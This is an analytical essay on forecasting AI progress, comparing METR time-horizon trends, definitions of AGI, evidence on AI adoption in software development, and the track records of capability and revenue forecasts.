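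METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends in these domains, but the horizons differed in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is one-hundredth as long as software's is 6.6 doublings behind, or 2.2 years if its horizon also doubles every four months.

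Even in research, success on tests may not carry over to tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from the November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

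The AI companies' own records show how models perform on real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these figures, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, slightly slower than on METR's tests. But the 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from 13 to 16 minutes.

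After adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, Naam reaches 16 minutes for OpenAI too. He reaches 9 minutes for Google. He concludes that the most influential forecasts greatly overestimate both what AI can do on real work and how fast it is improving. His case is strong for work that needs high reliability, but AI that succeeds half the time is improving much faster, and it is already useful when a person can check the result quickly. The 80% figures from the two-point fit are also less certain, because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either group. iXBT notes OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If staff now hand over harder work, the success rates understate progress.

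Naam finds that, at 80% success, the task lengths estimated from the Capabilities Index are 33 times as long as those AI completes at OpenAI. Some of this gap probably arises because people who know the work do it faster, since he notes that an expert in a field might need as little as a tenth of METR's time. A constant 33-fold gap would add five doublings, which would take 15 months at the fastest rate in the table and 2.7 years at the slowest. Naam thinks the gap is growing, in which case even the slowest rate would be too fast for real work.

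A deeper problem with choosing any level as AGI, Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, is that no measure of AI capability has equal units. An extra degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks is as big an improvement as going from one month to two. Someone who can run a one-month project may need few new skills to run a two-month one, so later doublings could be easier. They could also be harder, if long projects need judgement that short tasks never test.

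Passing a test does not establish that a system is AGI either. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on GPT-6 Astra as the model that marked the creation of AGI. The model had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently AI learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles, but 62.7% with the test's standard software. The organisation that runs the test replied that scoring near the maximum would not prove AGI.

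### If the rate itself changes

A steady doubling time also assumes that AI does not greatly speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that such a speedup may already be happening at one company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the horizon doubled every two months instead of every four, it would grow from 16 hours to one year in 14 months instead of 28.

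Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. But METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. For the best models across all companies, the rate has not doubled so far. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year is only 17% above Epoch's 14, and the two figures come from different versions of the index.

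### What current forecasts mean by AGI

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, relies on this kind of trend. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The group's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, said in November 2026 that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi disagrees with the project in *Quickly, There's No Time*, and puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

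The other three forecasts in the table come from two surveys. AI Impacts ran the one that Grace and colleagues reported.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can fully automate AI research | More likely than not in 2027, by Zvi's account |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 (median) |
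| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines that could fully automate every occupation | 2116 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |

The first threshold covers one occupation, in which AI developers have unusually good data and strong reasons to automate. The institute's threshold depends on whichever of hundreds of occupations is slowest to automate. A later date is therefore unsurprising, but it is possible to check whether the difference in thresholds alone could explain a 23-year gap.

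An absurdly demanding threshold would be a single task that fills a 40-year career, or 80,000 hours, which is 12.3 doublings from 16 hours. Requiring 99% success adds 6.6 doublings on the curve with *β* = 1, and allowing for Naam's 33-fold gap adds another 5. Even at the slowest rate, one doubling every 196 days, AI would complete all 24 in early 2039. Someone with a median forecast of 2050 must therefore expect the trend to slow down, or think that some jobs need abilities that the trend doesn't measure. Different definitions explain some of the 23-year disagreement, but most of it must reflect different beliefs about the technology.

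The 69-year gap between the two AI Impacts dates is harder to explain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models drafted and RAND's researchers checked and revised, offers two explanations. Its summary says that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. Its methods chapter instead attributes the gap to how the question was framed.

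Deployment could explain the gap only if respondents ignored the instruction to think about feasibility. Some may have, but the gap still looks too big. The RAND report puts the delay between the first adoption of electricity in American factories and its effect on productivity at two to four decades. If every respondent had added a delay that long to the date for all tasks, it would account for 29% to 58% of the 69 years.

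The change since the previous survey is also evidence against deployment as the main cause of the gap. In 2022 the two medians were 2060 and 2164, 104 years apart. If the gap measured how long employers would take to replace people, respondents must have cut that estimate by 35 years in about a year. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, and its rapid uptake may have changed some minds about adoption, but a change that large is hard to believe. More likely, many respondents had no stable view of a date so far away, and naming whole occupations made them think of obstacles that the word "tasks" did not. The survey therefore gives no usable estimate of how long firms would take to deploy AI that could already do the work.

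## Whether slow uptake means slow diffusion or missing ability

Anyone who forecasts the spread of current AI assumes that it could do far more than people now use it for, since otherwise there would be little left to spread. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) rejects that assumption. He thinks AI has changed work so little outside programming because the models lack abilities that most jobs need. People often explain the lack of change by saying that new technology takes a long time to diffuse, which Patel calls "cope". If he is right, use of today's AI will level off early, and a forecaster mainly needs to know when better AI will arrive.

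### Patel's comparison with hiring

Firms hire strangers all the time, even though they can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones and a bad choice is expensive. Patel thinks AI that matched a human worker would be less risky than a new hire. Once a firm had found a good AI worker, it could start more copies, and each copy could read the firm's messages and documents in minutes. He therefore expects firms to adopt such AI much more easily than they hire people.

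He quotes a similar argument from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who compares AGI with immigrants. Skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants join the economy immediately, and Byrnes expects AGI to be able to do whatever they do.

Patel says the main thing AI lacks is the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner with a biologist who had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that training a model to do that would be easy. But a person can learn each task like this from a few words of correction. To use AI instead, the laboratory would need a separate training process for its way of preparing slides and for each other small task, and few of these would be worth the cost.

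Patel sees further evidence in how AI companies spend their money. They buy practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, which would be pointless if the models could soon learn these skills on the job. Patel accepts that teaching models to use a common tool once is cheaper than having every customer's copy learn it, but he thinks most jobs also require skills specific to one company.

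His argument is strong against the view that AI already matches an office worker. It is weaker against the claim that firms underuse current AI, because a tool can be worth using long before it can replace an employee. Factories, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, which couldn't learn on the job either.

The two explanations can also both be true. Because AI can't pick up an insurer's unwritten rules by itself, the insurer has to write them down, connect the AI to its files and decide who will check the results. All this takes time, as people who expect slow diffusion say, but much of it is necessary only because the AI lacks that ability, as Patel says.

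### What laboratory revenue can show

Patel also argues from revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he thinks customers would pay trillions for AI that could do their jobs. He put the AI laboratories' revenue at roughly one ten-thousandth of those wages.

That was too large even when he wrote it. Four orders of magnitude below $20 trillion is $2 billion, but OpenAI's annualised revenue alone passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). By mid-August 2026, The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion. Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

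| Date | Annualised revenue | Gap if wages are $20 trillion | Gap if wages are $50 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | OpenAI, $20 billion | 1,000-fold | 2,500-fold |
| Mid-2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, $105 billion | 190-fold | 480-fold |

The table overstates how fast the gap closed, because its first row leaves out Anthropic. OpenAI's own revenue roughly doubled. Still, the gap in mid-2026 was between two and three orders of magnitude, not four.

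Patel could say that a 190-fold gap is still large enough to support him just as well, but revenue depends on price as well as on how much work AI does. If AI did half of all knowledge work for 1% of the wages, its sellers would earn 0.5% of what knowledge workers earn, which is a 200-fold gap. AI does far less than half of all knowledge work, but revenue alone wouldn't show that. Patel expects competition between AI companies to stay fierce, and competition pushes prices towards the cost of running the models rather than the wages of the people they could replace.

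Fast revenue growth does not settle the question either. Patel expected AI companies to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress on learning from experience. Two were already above $100 billion in mid-2026. Customers may have found more uses for abilities AI had in 2025, or paid for abilities that appeared in 2026.

Patel also thinks people overestimate what AI should earn because they compare it with the median worker. The best workers produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, while all copies of a model are about equally capable. AI as good as the median worker could therefore earn much less than its share of the tasks suggests, and AI as good as the best workers could earn much more.

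### What would slow AI that could do the job

Byrnes's comparison works best for immigrants whose new country lets them practise their profession. A surgeon who moves abroad often has to requalify before she can operate, however good she is. AI can't hold a licence at all, and it can't be sued. An insurer that let AI refuse claims would still have to answer to its customers and regulator, so it might keep a person to sign each refusal, and that person could become the slowest step.

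AI can read all of a firm's documents in minutes only if the firm gives it access. An insurer's files contain medical records and bank details, and sending them to another company's model may require new contracts and security checks. A new employee also needs permission to see the files, but the insurer has granted that many times before.

Copying an AI worker also copies its mistakes. A claims handler who misreads a clause gets some of one insurer's claims wrong, while a model that misreads it could get the same claims wrong at every insurer that uses it. A cautious insurer might therefore test AI for longer than it would test a new employee, even if the AI made fewer mistakes on average.

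These obstacles vary a lot between fields. In medicine, they could easily delay a fully capable AI by years, since approval and training already take that long for much narrower tools. But nobody needs a licence to write marketing copy or research a competitor's prices. If AI could do all of that work as well as an experienced employee and learn the firm's preferences, marketing departments should adopt it quickly. So although law and liability are a good explanation for slow uptake in hospitals, they don't explain much of it in marketing departments.

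### What happened when programmers got capable tools

Software is a useful test because programmers face few legal barriers and already have capable AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it becomes part of the product. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so conditions for adoption were close to ideal.

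Pull requests per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase was common to everyone at the company. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, adjusting for company-wide changes each month, they estimated an increase of 46%. Two stricter methods, which compare users only with people who had not yet started, give average increases of 14% and 18%, neither of which is significant at the 5% level. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

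The gain also took time, with output rising by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reaching about twice its earlier level after nine months. The company meanwhile had to change how it checked code, because the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. When people did review a change, they increasingly approved it without comment.

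Human review was a bottleneck outside the model that wrote the code, and the company took months to work around it, which fits slow diffusion. Patel could answer that people had to review the code only because they didn't trust AI to get it right. But the company handed over much of the checking, and the share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, so some of the human review may have been unnecessary. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

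Using AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and that 12% could be due to chance. Patel would expect this gap if work on old code depends on things that only long-serving staff know. But the newer repositories also use more modern technology, which could explain part of the difference.

AI revenue can be a poor measure of how much work AI does, as the company's bills show. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and it was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. That is about $10,300 a year, a small part of what most software companies pay a developer. But if every employer spent a similar fraction of wages on AI, the gap between AI revenue and wages would be far smaller than 190-fold, so low prices explain only some of it.

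### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a larger study, measured how much of the extra code became finished software. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Each developer who adopted an AI tool was matched with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when undetected AI use was less common. Developers who adopted autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent recorded 180% more commits (small bundles of code changes), but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

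Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model of production in stages. Each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human work. If the amount of human work stays the same, their estimates imply

*Y* = (0.75/*X*³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here *X* is how many times more the previous stage produces, and *Y* is how many times more this stage produces as a result. Doubling the input raises output by 43%, and even unlimited input raises it by only 59%, because people cannot process the rest. The estimates imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra AI output is a poor substitute for human work.

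The losses multiply over several stages. Autocomplete raised the number of lines of code by 228%, and in the model, releases come five stages later. Applying the formula five times gives a 9.1% increase in releases, close to the 10.2% that Demirer and colleagues measured. An unlimited supply of code would raise that increase only to 9.5%. They call the model highly stylised, but it shows how a tool could get much better at one task and barely affect the final product.

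Agents did better than this model predicts, probably because they also do some of the later work, such as preparing pull requests. A newer AI model can therefore remove a bottleneck by doing work that an earlier one did not do. If so, some of what looks like slow diffusion will disappear as AI improves, even if no firm adopts it faster.

Other bottlenecks have little to do with ability. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps may be bad, in which case better AI could improve them. Or people may not have time to find and use them, and better AI couldn't give them more time.

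### How to tell the two explanations apart

The two explanations predict different outcomes when a model stays the same, when a better one appears, and when fields face different legal barriers.

| Situation | If diffusion is slow | If ability is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model stays the same | Use keeps growing for years | Use soon levels off |
| A much better model appears | Use changes little at first | Use jumps |
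| Fields differ in regulation | Lightly regulated fields move first | Fields where AI does the work well move first |

Demirer and colleagues come close to testing two of these predictions. They studied developers who started using GitHub Copilot's autocomplete within three weeks of its release in mid-2022. As far as they know, the underlying model did not change until February 2023. The developers' output jumped at first, then fell back to a smaller gain and stopped growing. The output of early Claude Code users followed a similar pattern in 2025 while the models behind it improved only slightly, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of the growth in coding agents' effect on output came from better models rather than practice.

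They also cite Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi's study of Cursor, an AI code editor. Cursor users sent its agents 44% more messages a week after Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out, mostly for more complex tasks. This is what Patel's explanation predicts.

But this evidence covers only people who had already adopted AI, so it can't show how long everyone else will take. Autocomplete also takes little learning, and the Claude Code data include only about a month with the new model. A jump in use after a release may also come from an improvement to the product rather than the model. For example, the use of reasoning models rose when GPT-5 started choosing them automatically.

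The company that He and colleagues studied seems to support the opposite view, since developers' output kept rising as they used AI more, but the models were improving at the same time. Someone who started in July 2025 had nine months of practice by April 2026, and by then Claude Opus 4.6 had been out for two months. He and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of each release separately, and found that output fell by 19% after Opus 4.5 and rose by 85% after Opus 4.6. They then tested an invented release in August 2025 and found a fall of 21%. This estimated effect was as large as those of some real releases, so the method was clearly picking up other changes at the company.

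A firm could separate the effects of practice from those of better models by giving a random half of its staff each new model six months late. If the delayed group kept improving with the old model, practice or reorganisation would be the likely reason. If the other group moved ahead as soon as it got the new model, the old model must have lacked some ability.

The prediction about regulation is harder to test with software. *Agentic Much?* (2026) reports that nearly all the major AI companies had released a coding agent by spring 2025, and that adoption then "ballooned" as the agents became more capable. Programming is lightly regulated, but it is also among the things AI does best, so both explanations predict early adoption. A better test would compare the same work under different laws, such as contract review in countries with different rules about who may give legal advice.

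Differences between people who do similar work are easier to interpret. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026. While 81% had tried chatbots in their research, only 20% had adopted coding agents, which can write and run the code for a statistical analysis. Researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use these agents. The agents are no more capable at a top university, though researchers there may do somewhat different work. The gap more likely comes from differences in money, training and contact with colleagues who already use agents, which would make it a case of slow diffusion.

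The coding studies therefore support Patel's view of how much people gain from AI once they use it, while the survey supports slow diffusion as the explanation for who starts using it.

### Why a diffusion forecast needs a capability forecast

Suppose AI handles 20% of all insurance claims. If only half of insurers use it, and it could handle 40% of the claims at any insurer, its share will double as the others adopt it, even if the models never improve. If every insurer already uses it for everything it can do, its share will stay at 20% until a better model appears. The forecast for 2030 is twice as high in the first case as in the second, but a survey that reports only the 20% can't show which case is true.

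An insurer could find what limits current AI by testing it on real claims. Benchmark scores would be a poor substitute for such a trial. Patel admits that in 2020 he would have been certain that a model as good as Gemini 3, which Google released in 2025, could automate half of knowledge work.

To forecast adoption in 2030, the insurer also has to predict what AI will be able to do by then, and any error in that prediction carries over to the forecast. Suppose claims work needs AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time. If the trends METR has measured continue, such AI could arrive anytime between January 2027 and January 2028. Even if the insurer knew its competitors would take exactly two years to adopt it, the adoption date would still be uncertain by a year.

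Learning on the job is harder to predict because it has no comparable trend to extend. In December 2025 Patel guessed that AI might need another five to ten years (until about 2030 to 2035) to learn from experience as well as people do. He expects gradual progress, with early versions learning much less than a person would. An insurer might need only a system that can learn the company's rules from a few hundred corrected claims. That could arrive years before AGI, which Patel defines as AI that can automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. The insurer's forecast of adoption would then depend on when AI gains that ability, not on when AGI arrives.

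## Which of the two can be predicted better

An insurer that has to predict AI's abilities before it can predict adoption could get either prediction wrong. Critics of diffusion forecasting go further and argue that capability is easier to predict than adoption. They give three reasons. Capability follows regular trends, while adoption depends on laws, institutions and firms' decisions. Better AI will replace today's systems before they have spread, so the technology whose diffusion is being forecast keeps changing. And AI may speed up its own adoption, in which case a forecast of adoption depends on a forecast of capability.

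### Regular trends and slow customers

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the first argument in February 2026. In *Dario Amodei*, Patel asked him why Anthropic was not buying more computing power if he expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners within a few years. Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology, giving a 90% chance that such AI, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", would exist within ten years. He also had a 50/50 hunch that it would take one to three. He was less certain how soon afterward it would earn trillions of dollars. He said that might take another year or two, or even five, though he doubted it would take five.

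Fortune (2026) contrasted Anthropic's caution with the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that the largest cloud companies were committing. Anthropic has to reserve data centres a year or two before it uses them. Its annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year and stood at around $10 billion at the start of 2026. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring it to $1 trillion, and two years of fivefold growth would bring it to $250 billion. Amodei said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of computing a year and earned only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

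Amodei expects the technology in one to three years and the revenue one to five years after that. These ranges describe his own uncertainty, and they are not very different.

A forecast can be right about what AI will be able to do without predicting how much work it will automate, as one of his earlier forecasts shows. Three years before the interview, he had told Patel to expect AI that people could hardly tell from a generally well-educated human in an hour's conversation. Patel thinks he was right. But Patel had assumed that such AI could automate large parts of office work, and it did not.

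Amodei also predicted in 2025 that AI would write 90% of lines of code within three to six months. He says this happened at Anthropic and at many companies that use its models, and that people wrongly took him to mean that firms would need 90% fewer programmers. The forecast was about how much AI would be used rather than what it would be able to do, and whether it came true depends on which companies one counts.

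A regular trend in test scores is not enough to predict when AGI will arrive, because the forecaster still has to choose what level counts as AGI. Parts of the spread of current systems are also regular. Farmer and Lafond's method can forecast the price of a fixed ability a year or two ahead, though with wide errors while the record is so short. Later decisions by boards and regulators about whether to go ahead with adoption are less regular.

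Something can also be easy to predict without being worth predicting. Even if METR's next time horizon is easy to forecast to within a few months, an insurer gains little from the forecast unless it knows what the longer horizon would let AI do with a claim. It likewise gains little from predicting that AI use in a survey will rise by three points every year if most users only ask a chatbot to shorten their emails.

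### Better AI may arrive first

Zvi makes the second argument when he criticises people who call AI "uncompetitive" for some job without realising that this is temporary. He mentions a user who told Sam Altman that Sol, an OpenAI model, was all they would ever need. Altman reposted the message and said the user was wrong. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra the month after Zvi's essay appeared.

This is a good objection to forecasts about AI of exactly today's ability. It is weaker against forecasts about AI in general, as the spread of hybrid corn showed. But those forecasts depend partly on how good later models will be, so anyone who makes them has accepted the critics' point.

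A columnist in Observer (2026) takes the other side and calls the date of AGI "the wrong variable to organize around". The columnist estimates that today's AI has had only 10 to 15% of its eventual effect, and that the rest will come as organisations, laws and labour markets catch up. The columnist expects this to take more than a decade, even if nobody released another model.

If so, a forecaster could ignore future models for years and study institutions instead. But the column gives no calculation for the 10 to 15%, and the coding studies suggest the opposite, since the gains in programmers' output came mostly from better models.

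### AI that installs itself

Scott Alexander makes the third argument in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten. He writes that computers spread slowly because a company needed an IT department, security experts and special software to use them, but AGI could do all that work itself. The day after a company signed a contract, the AI could start connecting itself to the company's systems and planning how to train the staff.

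A programmer can start using Claude Code in minutes, but Amodei says large companies still adopt it many months after start-ups do. Their lawyers and security teams have to approve it. Senior managers have to justify spending perhaps $50 million, then explain to the people below them how 3,000 developers will get access. Old software may also block the tool. Claude could rewrite that software, Amodei says, but someone has to tell it to.

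Alexander is writing about much better AI, so these delays don't refute him, but they suggest that AI would shorten some steps more than others. Suppose an insurer needs 18 months to connect AI to its systems and train its staff, and another six months for approvals. AI that did the first part in one month would cut the total from 24 months to seven. A forecaster who correctly predicted every approval could still be wrong by 17 months because they didn't know whether AI could do the first part that quickly.

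This makes the two kinds of forecast go wrong together. If AI improves faster than expected, a forecaster will probably predict dates that are too late for both the ability and its use. The argument matters less for the next year or two, when people will still do most of the installing.

### Alexander's estimates

In June 2026, Alexander estimated how long these waits would last. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His diffusion gap is the time from AGI until AI actually does half of those jobs, and his "superhuman gap" is the time from AGI until AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields.

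| Wait | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until AGI | By 2027 | By 2034 | By 2045 |
| Diffusion gap | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | Not given |
| Superhuman gap | Under 1 year | Under 4 years | Under 10 years |

Alexander's 25% and 50% points are seven years apart for both AGI and the diffusion gap, so by this measure he is equally certain about both. In proportion to the wait, he is a little more certain about diffusion. His median diffusion gap is about three times his 25% figure, while his median date for AGI was nearly six times as far from June 2026 as his 25% date, the end of 2027. The later halves of the two distributions can't be compared because he gives no 75% figure for diffusion, as he thinks other changes will have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then.

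He offers ten years only as a "naive median estimate". Personal computers took about 20 years to go from invaluable in most jobs to common in most jobs, and AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way. He attributes almost all the chance of a longer gap to regulation, and thinks the main reason for a shorter one would be AI that organises its own spread. So his uncertainty about diffusion comes largely from the two things the critics mention, institutions and AI's own abilities.

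The date when AI does half of knowledge work is harder to predict than either the wait for AGI or the gap between AGI and that date, since it depends on the sum of both. A reader of Astral Codex Ten multiplied together the 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and the 25% chance of a gap under three years, and got a 1 in 16 chance that AI does half of knowledge work by 2030. If the wait and the gap are independent, the true figure must be somewhat higher, because AGI in 2028 followed by a gap of 18 months would also count. If the same progress that brings AGI early also makes it spread fast, the figure is higher still.

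Other readers tried to turn the estimates into a bet. One argued that anybody who gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027 should bet at three to one that employment in knowledge work will be collapsing by the end of that year. Several replied that AI being able to do a job is different from AI doing it. One was not sure that employment would collapse even if AI did the work, and said that AI writes more than 90% of code while the market for programmers has barely changed. To settle the bet, they would need separate measures of what AI can do and what it does, and probably of job losses too.

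Alexander's median for the superhuman gap is six years shorter than his median for diffusion. He concludes that in most timelines, superhuman AI arrives before human-level AI has finished spreading. His figures support this, but not overwhelmingly. If the two gaps are independent and the probability is spread evenly within each range, superhuman AI comes first about 60 to 70% of the time. In his most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031. AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s, and around the same time, AI in the laboratories can produce a century's worth of technology in a year.

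That is good support for the argument that better AI arrives before its predecessor has spread. But Alexander estimates how fast AGI would spread, not how fast today's AI will. He gives no date by which half of insurers will use existing systems, and someone could accept all his figures and still think that date is easy to predict.

### Forecasts made a year ahead

In one survey, the same people forecast test scores and revenue over the same year, which allows a fairly direct comparison. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) reports that 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

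| What they forecast | At the start | Forecast | Outcome | Error in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Under a month |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | Under a month |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 3 months too early |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 3 months too late |
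| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 5 months too late |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 5 months too late |

The last column converts the errors into time by assuming steady progress during 2025, with scores rising by the same number of points each month and revenue by the same percentage. The conversion is rough. The FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was still open, so only some respondents knew about the jump when they answered.

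The starting revenue figure was also out of date, because the organisers used a number for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch thinks the right figure for December would have been $6.4 billion, and the last column is based on that. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold from the corrected start.

Epoch found the revenue error the most striking result of the survey because the respondents expected very rapid progress. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Measured in time, though, the revenue forecast was about as far off as the one for Cybench. It looks much worse than a test score that is wrong by 20 points because revenue was growing so fast that a forecast five months late was wrong by a factor of nearly two.

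Ajeya Cotra, who came third, made the same mistake. She reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she predicted somewhat too high a score on almost every test but expected only $17 billion of revenue. She calls this the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate progress on tests and overestimate how useful AI is in practice.

Revenue is only a partial measure of adoption, and the survey had no question about how many people or firms would use AI. That leaves five forecasts about capability and one partly about adoption, which are too few to show that either is easier to predict.

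Forecasters were less accurate on questions about thresholds than on most of the test scores. In the survey, they estimated the chance that OpenAI's ratings of the danger from its models would rise during 2025 in each of several areas. The median forecaster gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

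Three questions are too few to establish a track record, and the ratings depend on OpenAI's judgement as well as on its models. But people face the same difficulty in forecasting AGI. Many forecasters doubted that models could help non-experts make such weapons, and they could not tell from a trend in test scores when OpenAI would decide otherwise.

Predicting AI test scores accurately is also weak evidence of having the right date for AGI. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the median forecaster was about right on test scores and expected human-level machine intelligence in 2030. It adds that, naively, this suggests AI is on track for 2030. But people who expected human-level machine intelligence after 2030 predicted the scores about as well as people who expected it earlier. Some of those with later dates may expect the same scores but think they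 matter less.

The project's own staff did well. Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They predicted the rise in Cybench scores better than most, but did worse on the software and machine learning tests, where they expected more progress than there was.

### What happened to the forecasts for 2026

Forecasts of both capability and revenue for the end of 2026 have mostly turned out too low. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a task AI would complete with 80% success on METR's test by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

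The same panel expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, while its superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, expected this by 2028. AI may already have reached it. If GPT-6 Astra completes week-long tasks half the time, its 80% horizon is about 10 hours on the curve used earlier for METR's results. METR has changed many of its tasks since the survey, so this is an imperfect test of the forecast. But the 2030 date would look too late unless those changes explain much of the result.

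Cotra gave ranges with her forecasts for 2026, which makes them easier to judge. She expected a 50% time horizon of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. A working week would be close to the top of that range. She expected Epoch's Capabilities Index to rise from 154 to 169, close to its recent growth of, by her account, 15.5 points a year. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined revenue of $110 billion, with a range from $60 billion to $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $105 billion by the summer, so her median was probably too low, but the outcome should fall well inside her range.

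Anthropic also planned for too little revenue growth. Starting from $10 billion in January, tenfold annual growth would have produced about $38 billion by the end of July. Reuters' source put the figure above $65 billion. Amodei had guessed in February that growth would slow somewhat during the year, but it was equivalent to about 25-fold a year. Even at the tenfold rate, revenue would have reached $65 billion less than three months later, which is a small error for most purposes, though perhaps not for a company that has to order data centres two years ahead.

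### Forecasts made three years ahead

Capability looks much less predictable over a longer period. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes the results for the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened.

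| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

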